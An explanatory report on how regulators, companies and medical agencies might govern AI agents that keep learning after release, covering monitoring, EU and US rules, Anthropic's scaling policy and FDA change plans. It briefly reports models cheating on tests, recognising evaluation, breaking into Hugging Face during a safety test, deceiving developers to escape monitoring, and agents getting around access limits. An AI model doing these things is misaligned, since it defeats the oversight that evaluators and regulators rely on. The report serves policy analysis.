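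Retesting a system after every change would be safest, but it isn't feasible when millions of users each have a copy that learns different things. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest running many copies in a controlled environment instead. Some would meet ordinary simulated users, some would meet hostile ones, and others could choose what to do next. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning and test each copy. For an agent like Voyager, this would show which skills it tends to acquire and how often it acquires dangerous ones.

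A monitor could then be trained on the records from these runs. It would use a released agent's current state and upcoming inputs to predict how the agent's behavior will change, ideally early enough for someone to step in.

Two obstacles could defeat the plan. One is sensitivity to small differences, which is why weather forecasts fail beyond a certain point. Two agents that start out almost the same may diverge until no monitor can predict where either will end up. Voyager found similar numbers of items in each of its three runs, but made a diamond tool in only one. Three runs are far too few to show mathematical chaos, but they show that copies of one agent can finish with different abilities.

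The other obstacle is that a system may have several end states, which mathematicians call *attractors*. An agent that stores certain skills is more likely to retrieve them, use them and write similar ones, so it may settle into a pattern. Evaluators could run a thousand copies that all settle into harmless patterns and still miss a harmful one. An attacker might find it by choosing inputs that ordinary users would never send.

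In both cases, it is much easier to prove that the problem exists than that it doesn't. One pair of diverging runs is enough to demonstrate sensitivity, but no number of runs that don't diverge can rule it out everywhere.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think the severity of these problems will depend on the system, and that researchers should start measuring it on the agents people use now. They also ask developers to prefer more predictable designs, such as agents that stop learning after a certain amount of experience or return to an earlier state when a monitor can no longer predict their behavior. Returning to an earlier state should be fairly simple for a skill library, since the operator can restore an old copy of the files. But the recommendations are voluntary, and the method is still mostly a plan. The closest existing example they cite predicts how a language model's behavior shifts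 as evidence builds up in its context, not over months of use.

### Can testers keep up?

Following many copies of an agent for weeks would take far more time and computing power than testing it once, and testers are already short of both. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days rather than weeks with a new model before its release. Several testers often share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before finishing a large test.

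Good tests are also becoming expensive to make. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder cybersecurity benchmark in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more on tests and learning to recognize when someone is testing them. A good result may therefore show only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

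Axios relied on interviews with a handful of testers, who would benefit from more time and access, and gives no figures for how common the short deadlines are. But there is other evidence of problems with outside testing. METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the best agents, and the European Commission wrote in 2025 that outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested official technical standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research, and was directing companies to a code of practice instead.

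Chan traces many of the problems to companies giving access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". In Europe, however, the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand information, evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can solve the access problem, but the Commission still needs people, computing power and good tests.

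Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training. He argues that a capable model with bad goals could do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. The week before Axios published its article, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Earlier testing could catch some dangers sooner, but testers would still have to test again after release to find out what an agent had learned from its users.

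## Can rules be updated without passing a new law?

Some rules can be updated without a new law. The European Commission can change parts of the AI Act by itself, expert groups can spell out the Act's broad duties, and Anthropic revised its own safety policy every few weeks in the first half of 2026. These changes are all faster than passing a law, but a quick update does little about an agent that writes its own skills unless the update requires someone to check what the agent has learned.

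### Powers delegated to officials

Legislatures often settle the principles of a law and leave some details to officials. The EU does this through *delegated acts*. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to use them to change the compute threshold when advances such as better algorithms make it necessary. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the change. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three more. An uncontested change could therefore take well under a year, compared with 39 months for the Act.

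But a fast procedure doesn't help if nobody starts it, and Bertuzzi reported that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to doing so.

A new compute threshold would not address an agent like Voyager, because the skills it stores add no training compute. Article 52 is more promising. It lets the Commission designate an individual model as a systemic risk, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII that include how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The Commission can change these criteria by delegated act, so it could probably add long-term memory. The resulting duties would still fall on the model's provider, not on whoever runs the agent.

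The limits on delegation protect democratic control. Under the EU treaties, the Commission may change only "non-essential" parts of a law, and Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act but not rewrite it. A whole new set of duties for people who run learning agents would almost certainly need new legislation.

California gives its officials less power. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, so any update still requires a new law. The recommendations may still be useful, because American state legislatures are active on AI. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which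 almost 150 became law.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them, and companies have to prepare for rules that might not last.

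### Codes of practice

The AI Act gives little detail on how providers of systemic-risk models should assess and reduce the risks, so a code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and finished more than two months after its legal deadline. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

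That chapter comes closer to covering learning after release than the Act does. A provider must update its report to the Commission if a model's abilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computation when the model is used. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The code also requires providers to keep monitoring their models after release, which Goemans and colleagues see as part of an emerging norm.

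Under this code, OpenAI would have had to consider what agents with skill libraries could do with GPT-4, and to reassess this six months later. It might still have missed what those agents could do, because a provider can see the requests an agent sends to its model but not the skill library, which is stored on someone else's computer. If the model's weights are public, the provider may not even see the requests.

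Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers also watch agent benchmarks and code-sharing sites, and retest a model when somebody finds a better way to use it. This would have worked for Voyager, whose creators published their code, but it won't work for a criminal group that keeps its agent secret. Goemans and colleagues also say that testers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the most it could ever do. A test designed this way could account for skills that an agent accumulates over a few months.

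This approach again gives up some democratic control. Nobody elected the experts who wrote the code, and the companies it regulates had a say in the wording. A regulator with few engineers of its own has trouble avoiding their involvement, because the companies hold much of the relevant knowledge.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

Leading AI companies have also written rules for themselves. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, explains that a company usually names a dangerous ability in advance, along with the protections it would need if a model had it. In the original version of the idea, if the protections weren't ready, the company would stop developing stronger models until they were. People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on such a rule, since it imposes little burden if the ability never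 appears.

Painter, the policy director at METR, considers automated AI research an especially important threshold. If AI systems can improve themselves, a company can no longer be confident about what they can't do.

Three leading companies define this threshold differently:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, has a "High" level, at which a model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. At the "Critical" level, AI either does research better than human scientists or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.
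- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, has one threshold for AI that has substantially sped up AI progress. Another is for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a single threshold that a company can reach in two ways. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI could double the pace of progress.

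Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If normal progress multiplies effective compute (which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms) by $g$ each year, the doubled rate multiplies it by

$$g \times g = g^2$$

In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so $g$ is 9. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase in one year. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the change, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

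#### A threshold rewritten, then reached

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. This process can move faster than any legislature could. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, four to six weeks apart.

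Several of these changes concerned the threshold for automated research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that its models had crossed the old threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, then clarified the new threshold in April and narrowed it in July. Under the July version, the threshold is met only if progress as a whole speeds up. AI tools that kept progress at its old rate would not meet it, even if progress would have slowed to a third of that rate without them.

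Anthropic had a fairly good reason for narrowing its threshold, although a company that does this as it nears the threshold invites suspicion. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that. The change didn't let Anthropic avoid anything either. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

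A day earlier, the company had published its judgment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. These judgments concern a single model, so they are compatible with the position on the company's pace. The rule about pace applied where a rule covering only tested models would not have.

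The policy also counts expected progress, which matters because benchmarks lag behind research. Zinner points out that by the time an acceleration appears in benchmark scores, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic acknowledged in a filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to recognize a significant acceleration until afterward.

#### What reaching the threshold changes

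Under its policy, Anthropic now plans to log all critical AI development centrally and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and regular risk reports with at least one outside reviewer.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy promises a delay only in limited cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all of them can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will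 determine how fast AI development proceeds.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises on which people had based important decisions. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the same policy change, Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. That argument may be right, but it means the commitment was weaker than many people thought. Both points can be true, and together they show the main weakness of rules a company can change by itself.

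#### Who checks the company?

Outsiders can judge a threshold like this only with the company's help. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97, just short of the required 2, from figures in the private version of the report, and that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward "not crossed". In November, Cotra concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

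With a result this close to the line, the details of the evidence matter a lot. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. That danger is real, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment.

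Outside review can still be useful. After Anthropic's February risk report, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But such reviews require skilled people with time to do them. Painter worries that companies will publish long evaluations that nobody outside reads closely. He also says that some small developers have fewer than 30 employees and might have to move all of them to security work to meet the strictest standards.

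California has made part of this system enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the state is enforcing rules that the companies write. Anthropic uses a separate document for this, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its *System Card* (2026) lists that document alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary.

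These thresholds concern AI research, so an agent that learns to smelt iron, or even to break into a hospital, would not trigger them. They would be more useful for an agent that improves its own scaffold inside a laboratory. If the agent speeds up research enough, the effect should appear in the company's pace, whether the agent's weights, code or stored skills have changed.

Anthropic once had a rule that was more relevant to agents outside the laboratory. From October 2024, it had to repeat its full tests after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, even without a much larger training run. It had extended the interval from three months because that left too little time for good tests. It also admitted that some earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The current policy requires a risk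 report covering all publicly released models every three to six months.

### Rules for companies, systems, agents and clouds

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate large frontier AI developers rather than individual models, and identify those developers by something like their spending on AI research. SB 53 already does this in part, since its strictest duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as compute.

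Rules that apply to a company suit fast-changing AI because they cover the company whatever it builds. They can require it to have staff who report problems, a safety committee and a review before it gives a model much more time to reason. These duties can start before a release, when laws about products don't yet apply. But Goemans and colleagues warn that such rules can turn into box-ticking, that licensing could protect established companies from new competitors, and that rules for large developers do little about open models that anyone can modify.

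They describe three further kinds of rule, which would cover more of the people involved. *System governance* puts duties on a business that builds a product on someone else's model. If a programming assistant is much more capable than its base model, the assistant's maker is best placed to test it. But such products are hard to identify. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly advise lawmakers to identify the actor best able to prevent a particular harm. For harm from an agent's stored skills, that actor will often be the business running the agent, because it can read the files that contain them.

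*Agent governance* covers what an agent may do, which accounts it can use and how others can identify it. It seems the most promising approach for a self-improving agent, because a limit on access can hold even if nobody notices a new skill. Suppose a company lets an agent read customer records but gives it no way to send them anywhere. If the agent later writes itself a program for sending them, the program won't work. The limits still need testing, because an agent could learn to get around them.

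*Cloud governance* relies on the companies that rent out computing power. They could verify their customers' identities, scan a small share of activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual amounts of computation. Goemans and colleagues think these signals work best in combination, and they take the problems of privacy and cost seriously. An agent with a skill library may be harder to spot, because once it has learned a task it may use less computation and look more ordinary. Voyager's library, for instance, nearly halved the work of making a diamond pickaxe.

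Most of this is still a list of ideas to investigate. Goemans and colleagues concede that critics may call it premature and may fear a patchwork of overlapping rules, but they think it would be worse to wait until rules about models fail.

### Incident reports

Incident reporting doesn't require anyone to predict what agents will learn, and a report can reach officials within days. The EU's code gives providers between 2 and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. California usually allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require reports within 72 hours.

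These deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident or has good reason to suspect it. If a user's agent causes harm with a skill it wrote itself, the model's developer may be the last to find out. California's definition also requires actual harm in most cases. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. If an agent quietly acquires a dangerous skill but hasn't used it, that alone does not count as an incident.

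SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are probably the law's best source of early warning about self-improving research agents. They go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires and will need staff who can judge whether an assessment is rigorous or merely reassuring.

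### Review and expiry dates

A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule, but not to change it. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. At the recent rate of progress, the best score on Epoch's index would rise by more than 50 points in the four years between full evaluations.

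*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* proposes that public bodies using AI review their rules more often, every three or six months, to take account of incidents, near misses, model updates and any increase in what an AI system does by itself. Certain findings would automatically trigger stricter controls, such as an independent review or a suspension. Nobody has tested this framework as a whole. But a check for increased autonomy might well catch an agent that has been building up skills, and a public body could introduce this check without new legislation.

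An expiry clause is stronger, but it can end a law that hardly anybody wants to lose. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from liability when they shared information about attacks, was set to expire after ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025 as the government headed into a shutdown, and Congress revived it only in November. If an AI law lapsed this way, incident reporting could stop for weeks.

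Frequent revision can also cost businesses money. Colorado passed its law on high-risk AI in May 2024, but Curl and Rozenshtein report that by March 2026 the state had delayed it until at least June 2026. A company that prepared early may have spent money complying with rules that later change, which gives others a reason to wait.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Time to change the rules | Binding force | Would it notice an agent's new skills? |
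|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated acts | Several months | Full legal force | No, but they can help bring the agent's base model under the law |
| California's yearly review | Up to a year, and then a new law | None until the legislature acts | No |
| EU code of practice | About nine months for the first version | Voluntary, but backed by legal duties | Sometimes, if the provider can see them |
| Company safety policies | Weeks | Mostly voluntary | Mainly if they speed up the company's own research |
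| Rules for agents and those who run them | Mostly still proposals | Depends on the law | Yes, if somebody inspects the stored skills |
| Incident reports | No change needed; reports arrive within days | Full legal force in California | Usually only after harm |
| Review and expiry dates | Months to years | Expiry is automatic, but a review may change nothing | Only if reviewers look for them |

Rules that companies write for themselves are the fastest to change, but also the easiest to weaken. The EU code offers a better balance for agents like Voyager. An update to the code could call for providers to regularly test their models in agents that have been learning for several months, and the Commission already has the power to demand the results. These tests would show what such agents tend to learn, but each customer would still be responsible for finding dangerous skills in its own files.

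## How do medical regulators approve software that changes after approval?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a manufacturer's plan for some future changes to a medical device, including the tests each change must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. This approach suits a product with one narrow job, but it would be much harder to use for an agent that decides what to learn.

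### Locked and adaptive software

The FDA normally approves a device as the manufacturer tested it. The manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is a problem for software that learns. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* explains that an algorithm that keeps changing could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

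A *locked* algorithm gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer changes it. An *adaptive* algorithm changes as it receives new data. Many products fall in between. For example, a manufacturer might retrain the model once a year and check the result before releasing it. Some software may also adapt to each hospital separately, so one product exists in many versions.

If a regulator approves only the version of an algorithm it has seen, every significant improvement has to wait for another review, but if it approves whatever the algorithm may become, the original tests mean very little. Ethicists call this choice "the update problem", according to *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025). A *predetermined change control plan* is a compromise between the two options.

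### What a plan contains

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019, and the first ones appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024, 68 months after the discussion paper and much longer than the EU took to pass the AI Act. Manufacturers didn't have to wait for it, because the FDA was already trying the method on individual devices.

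FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the August 2025 edition keeps:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterward.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
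- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court. The agency will consider automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them.

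Changes must also stay within the device's intended use. The guidance illustrates this with imaginary products:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that analyzes skin lesions for doctors | Running on phones with good enough cameras | Using a thermal camera, or advising patients directly |
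| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Finding more of them, or working with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

In the last example, the software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, and it learned both from the same images, but the manufacturer still has to apply again. In the first, the monitor gains its new ability by accident during retraining, and the manufacturer needs a new approval to sell it for that purpose.

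### Fibresolve, from version 1 to version 2

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, sometimes by surgical biopsy. Imvaria's Fibresolve software helps by analyzing chest CT scans. The FDA authorized Fibresolve in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve under its plan.

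Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath), then combines the two models' results. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses version 1.

The update had to meet the original pass marks. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it detects, had to exceed 30%. Its specificity, the share of other patients that it correctly rules out, had to exceed 80%. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for chance. For sensitivity $s$, this means

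$$L(s_2-s_1) > -0.10$$

where $L$ is the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference.

Imvaria tested both versions on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Each version flagged 63 patients. Of those, 37 had the disease for version 2 and 34 for version 1, so sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. These improvements could be due to chance, but the test requires only that an update isn't much worse. Version 2 passed easily, because the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in sensitivity was a loss of 1.2 points.

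A margin like this could let small losses add up over many updates. Three updates that each lost 4 points would take sensitivity from 41% to 29%, though each might pass a comparison with the previous version. The fixed minimum of 30% guards against this, and the FDA also recommends comparing every new version with the original. An agent that adds skills every day would need both protections even more.

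The 300 patients were the same ones Imvaria had used to validate version 1, and Imvaria staff were among the authors of the new study. Reusing the patients once is reasonable, since the developers trained version 2 on data from other people. But a company that tests many versions on the same group will eventually choose some that perform well on that group only by chance.

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* limits this type of software to suggesting disease from CT images as one part of a wider assessment. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, a Fibresolve model can also predict mortality in several lung diseases. Imvaria would almost certainly need a new application to sell it for predicting mortality, and another to offer it as a complete diagnosis.

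The FDA's database (2025) lists a separate clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)" on 7 November 2025, just over four months after Imvaria applied. The FDA's letter confirms that this review covered the plan, although Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the plan was part of the 2024 authorization. If a later update would otherwise need its own review of similar length, the plan would save about four months each time.

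### How common the plans are, and how good

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, or about 17%, had approved plans for later changes. More than half of these were in radiology. Manufacturers of the other devices must apply again for each significant change.

There is much less evidence on whether the plans work well. Only 46% of the public summaries for those 168 devices reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and only 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. An outsider would therefore have trouble telling whether an update had made a device worse for some patients while leaving it no worse overall.

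The guidance also doesn't specify how to measure safety over time, a gap that *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticizes. The paper proposes that manufacturers keep showing that a model's probabilities are accurate and that its worst errors stay within set limits. Devices close to a limit would get more frequent reviews.

Monitoring matters because a locked model can also get worse, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating different patients. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert, explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that US quality rules require new checks after a design change, but performance can drift without such a change. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that draft guidance the FDA published in 2025 covers plans for detecting this drift.

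### The European version

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it in advance and the first assessment and technical documentation covered it.

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) finds that the US and EU approaches have much in common. The main difference is that the United States leaves such decisions to sector-specific agencies, while the EU's AI Act covers high-risk uses generally. The EU has therefore already extended the idea beyond medicine, for example to software that ranks job applicants. It has no experience with the rule yet, because the postponed duties for high-risk systems haven't started.

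Europe's separate law on medical devices doesn't explicitly mention adaptive AI, according to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), but it requires manufacturers to monitor devices after sale. Other countries may also adopt change plans. An international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for them, RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports.

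### A thought experiment: approving an agent's skills

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to manage its appointments. Like Voyager, the agent writes programs and saves the ones that work. The following plan is imaginary, but it has the same three parts as the FDA's.

The description of modifications can't list programs that nobody has written yet, so it lists kinds of skill:

| Kind of skill | Approved in advance? | Test for each new skill |
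|---|---|---|
| Finding free appointments | Yes | Gives the known right answer to made-up requests |
| Sending reminders from fixed templates | Yes | Reaches the right patient at the right time, and nobody else |
| Canceling appointments | Only if a person confirms each one | Never selects an urgent appointment |
| Deciding which patients are most urgent | No, because this is a medical judgment | New application |
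| Changing its own tests or permissions | No | None, because the software blocks it |

Each new program would run in a copy of the booking system with fictional patients. The number of runs depends on how rare errors must be. If a program makes a serious error in a fraction $p$ of cases, its chance of getting through $n$ independent runs without one is $(1-p)^n$. To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester needs

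$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The program must complete about 3,000 runs without a serious error to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with this much confidence. A computer could probably do this quickly. Writing test cases that resemble real requests and keeping them hidden from the agent would be harder. A critic like Voyager's wouldn't be reliable enough to judge the runs.

A program that failed would stay out of the library. All learning would stop if the agent attempted a forbidden action, if errors in real use exceeded a set limit, or if the library had gained 50 skills since the last test of the whole system. The hospital would then restore the last library that passed. In its guidance, the FDA likewise asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version.

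Learning should also stop when the supplier changes the base model, because the agent might then use the same skills differently. The FDA has already asked for ideas on how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates of other companies' models, according to Covington.

Trajectory tests before approval could also help identify useful kinds of skill to add to the list. With these limits, the plan looks workable for appointments.

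### Where the plan breaks down

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) presents change control plans as the key to regulating every stage of medical AI, up to agents that improve themselves. That seems too optimistic for an agent that sets its own goals. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes, while Voyager's instructions were to discover as many different things as possible. A regulator could approve a broad category such as "administrative tasks", but it couldn't say in advance what test each new skill should pass. Narrow categories would make the agent safer but let it learn much less.

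Skills that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. Suppose one program stops sending reminders to any phone number that has failed once, and another suggests canceling appointments that patients haven't confirmed. Each passes its own test. But a patient whose phone was off for an hour could stop getting reminders, not confirm, and lose the appointment when a busy clerk approves the suggested cancellation.

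The FDA's impact assessment is supposed to catch such effects, but it assumes few changes. The 42 helper functions that the Gemini agents wrote in Minecraft form 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three. Testers could skip most of these combinations by checking only programs that call each other, but they would miss the appointment problem, because the two programs affect each other only through the patient's record.

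The most basic difficulty is that a general-purpose agent has no single intended use. Fibresolve's sensitivity can be measured because the software answers one question and doctors can establish the right answer. No such figure exists for an agent that both books appointments and writes accounting software. A regulator could approve the agent for one job in one hospital, but not for everything it might learn to do. The FDA similarly requires manufacturers of medical products built on general-purpose models to evaluate the finished device.

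In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. In it, the agency asks, among other things, whether agents need extra oversight when they take many steps by themselves, use outside tools or leave less room for human review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper has drawn more than 500 comments with competing advice, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

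One idea in the paper is to evaluate such products somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors, with exams, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. This would suit a general agent better than a list of planned changes, because a medical license covers broad competence and leaves room to learn. But exams work for doctors partly because people who do well on some tasks tend to do well on others. AI abilities vary more from task to task, as METR's results for programming and computer use show, so an agent would need many more exams than a doctor and would have to retake them as its skills changed.

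## How fast can governments act when they think a model is dangerous?

A government can cut off a model within hours if it has power over the company that runs it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order late on a Friday afternoon, and by that night the company had switched off its two newest models for every customer. But the public evidence for the order is thin, its legal basis was doubtful, and the department withdrew it after 18 days. The other American measures that year were mostly voluntary. By comparison, the EU's AI Act entered into force 39 months after the European Commission proposed it.

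| Date in 2026 | Action | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump asks companies to show the government their most capable models before release | Yes |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No |
| By 25 June | White House offices ask OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Officially, yes |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again | – |
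| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models | – |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a safety accord | Yes |
| 3 December | The companies and a federal task force set dates for carrying it out | Yes |

### The voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company called it too dangerous for public release. About two months later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

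Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. All of this is voluntary, and a clause rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

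Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls the order a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds more continuity, since the government still relied on voluntary testing and existing powers. Both descriptions seem fair, because the government was asking for something new but had no new way to require it.

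Officials finished the details by their August deadline, but The Next Web reported that the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for deciding which models are covered are classified. Forlini (2026) writes in Fortune that only companies that may take part will know how the process works. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test. But outsiders can't tell whether officials test a model alone or inside an agent with memory and stored skills.

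### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anyone who got around Fable's safeguards might therefore gain access to abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

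The Commerce Department's letter arrived on Friday at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. ABC News published an Associated Press report, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), at 10:29 that night.

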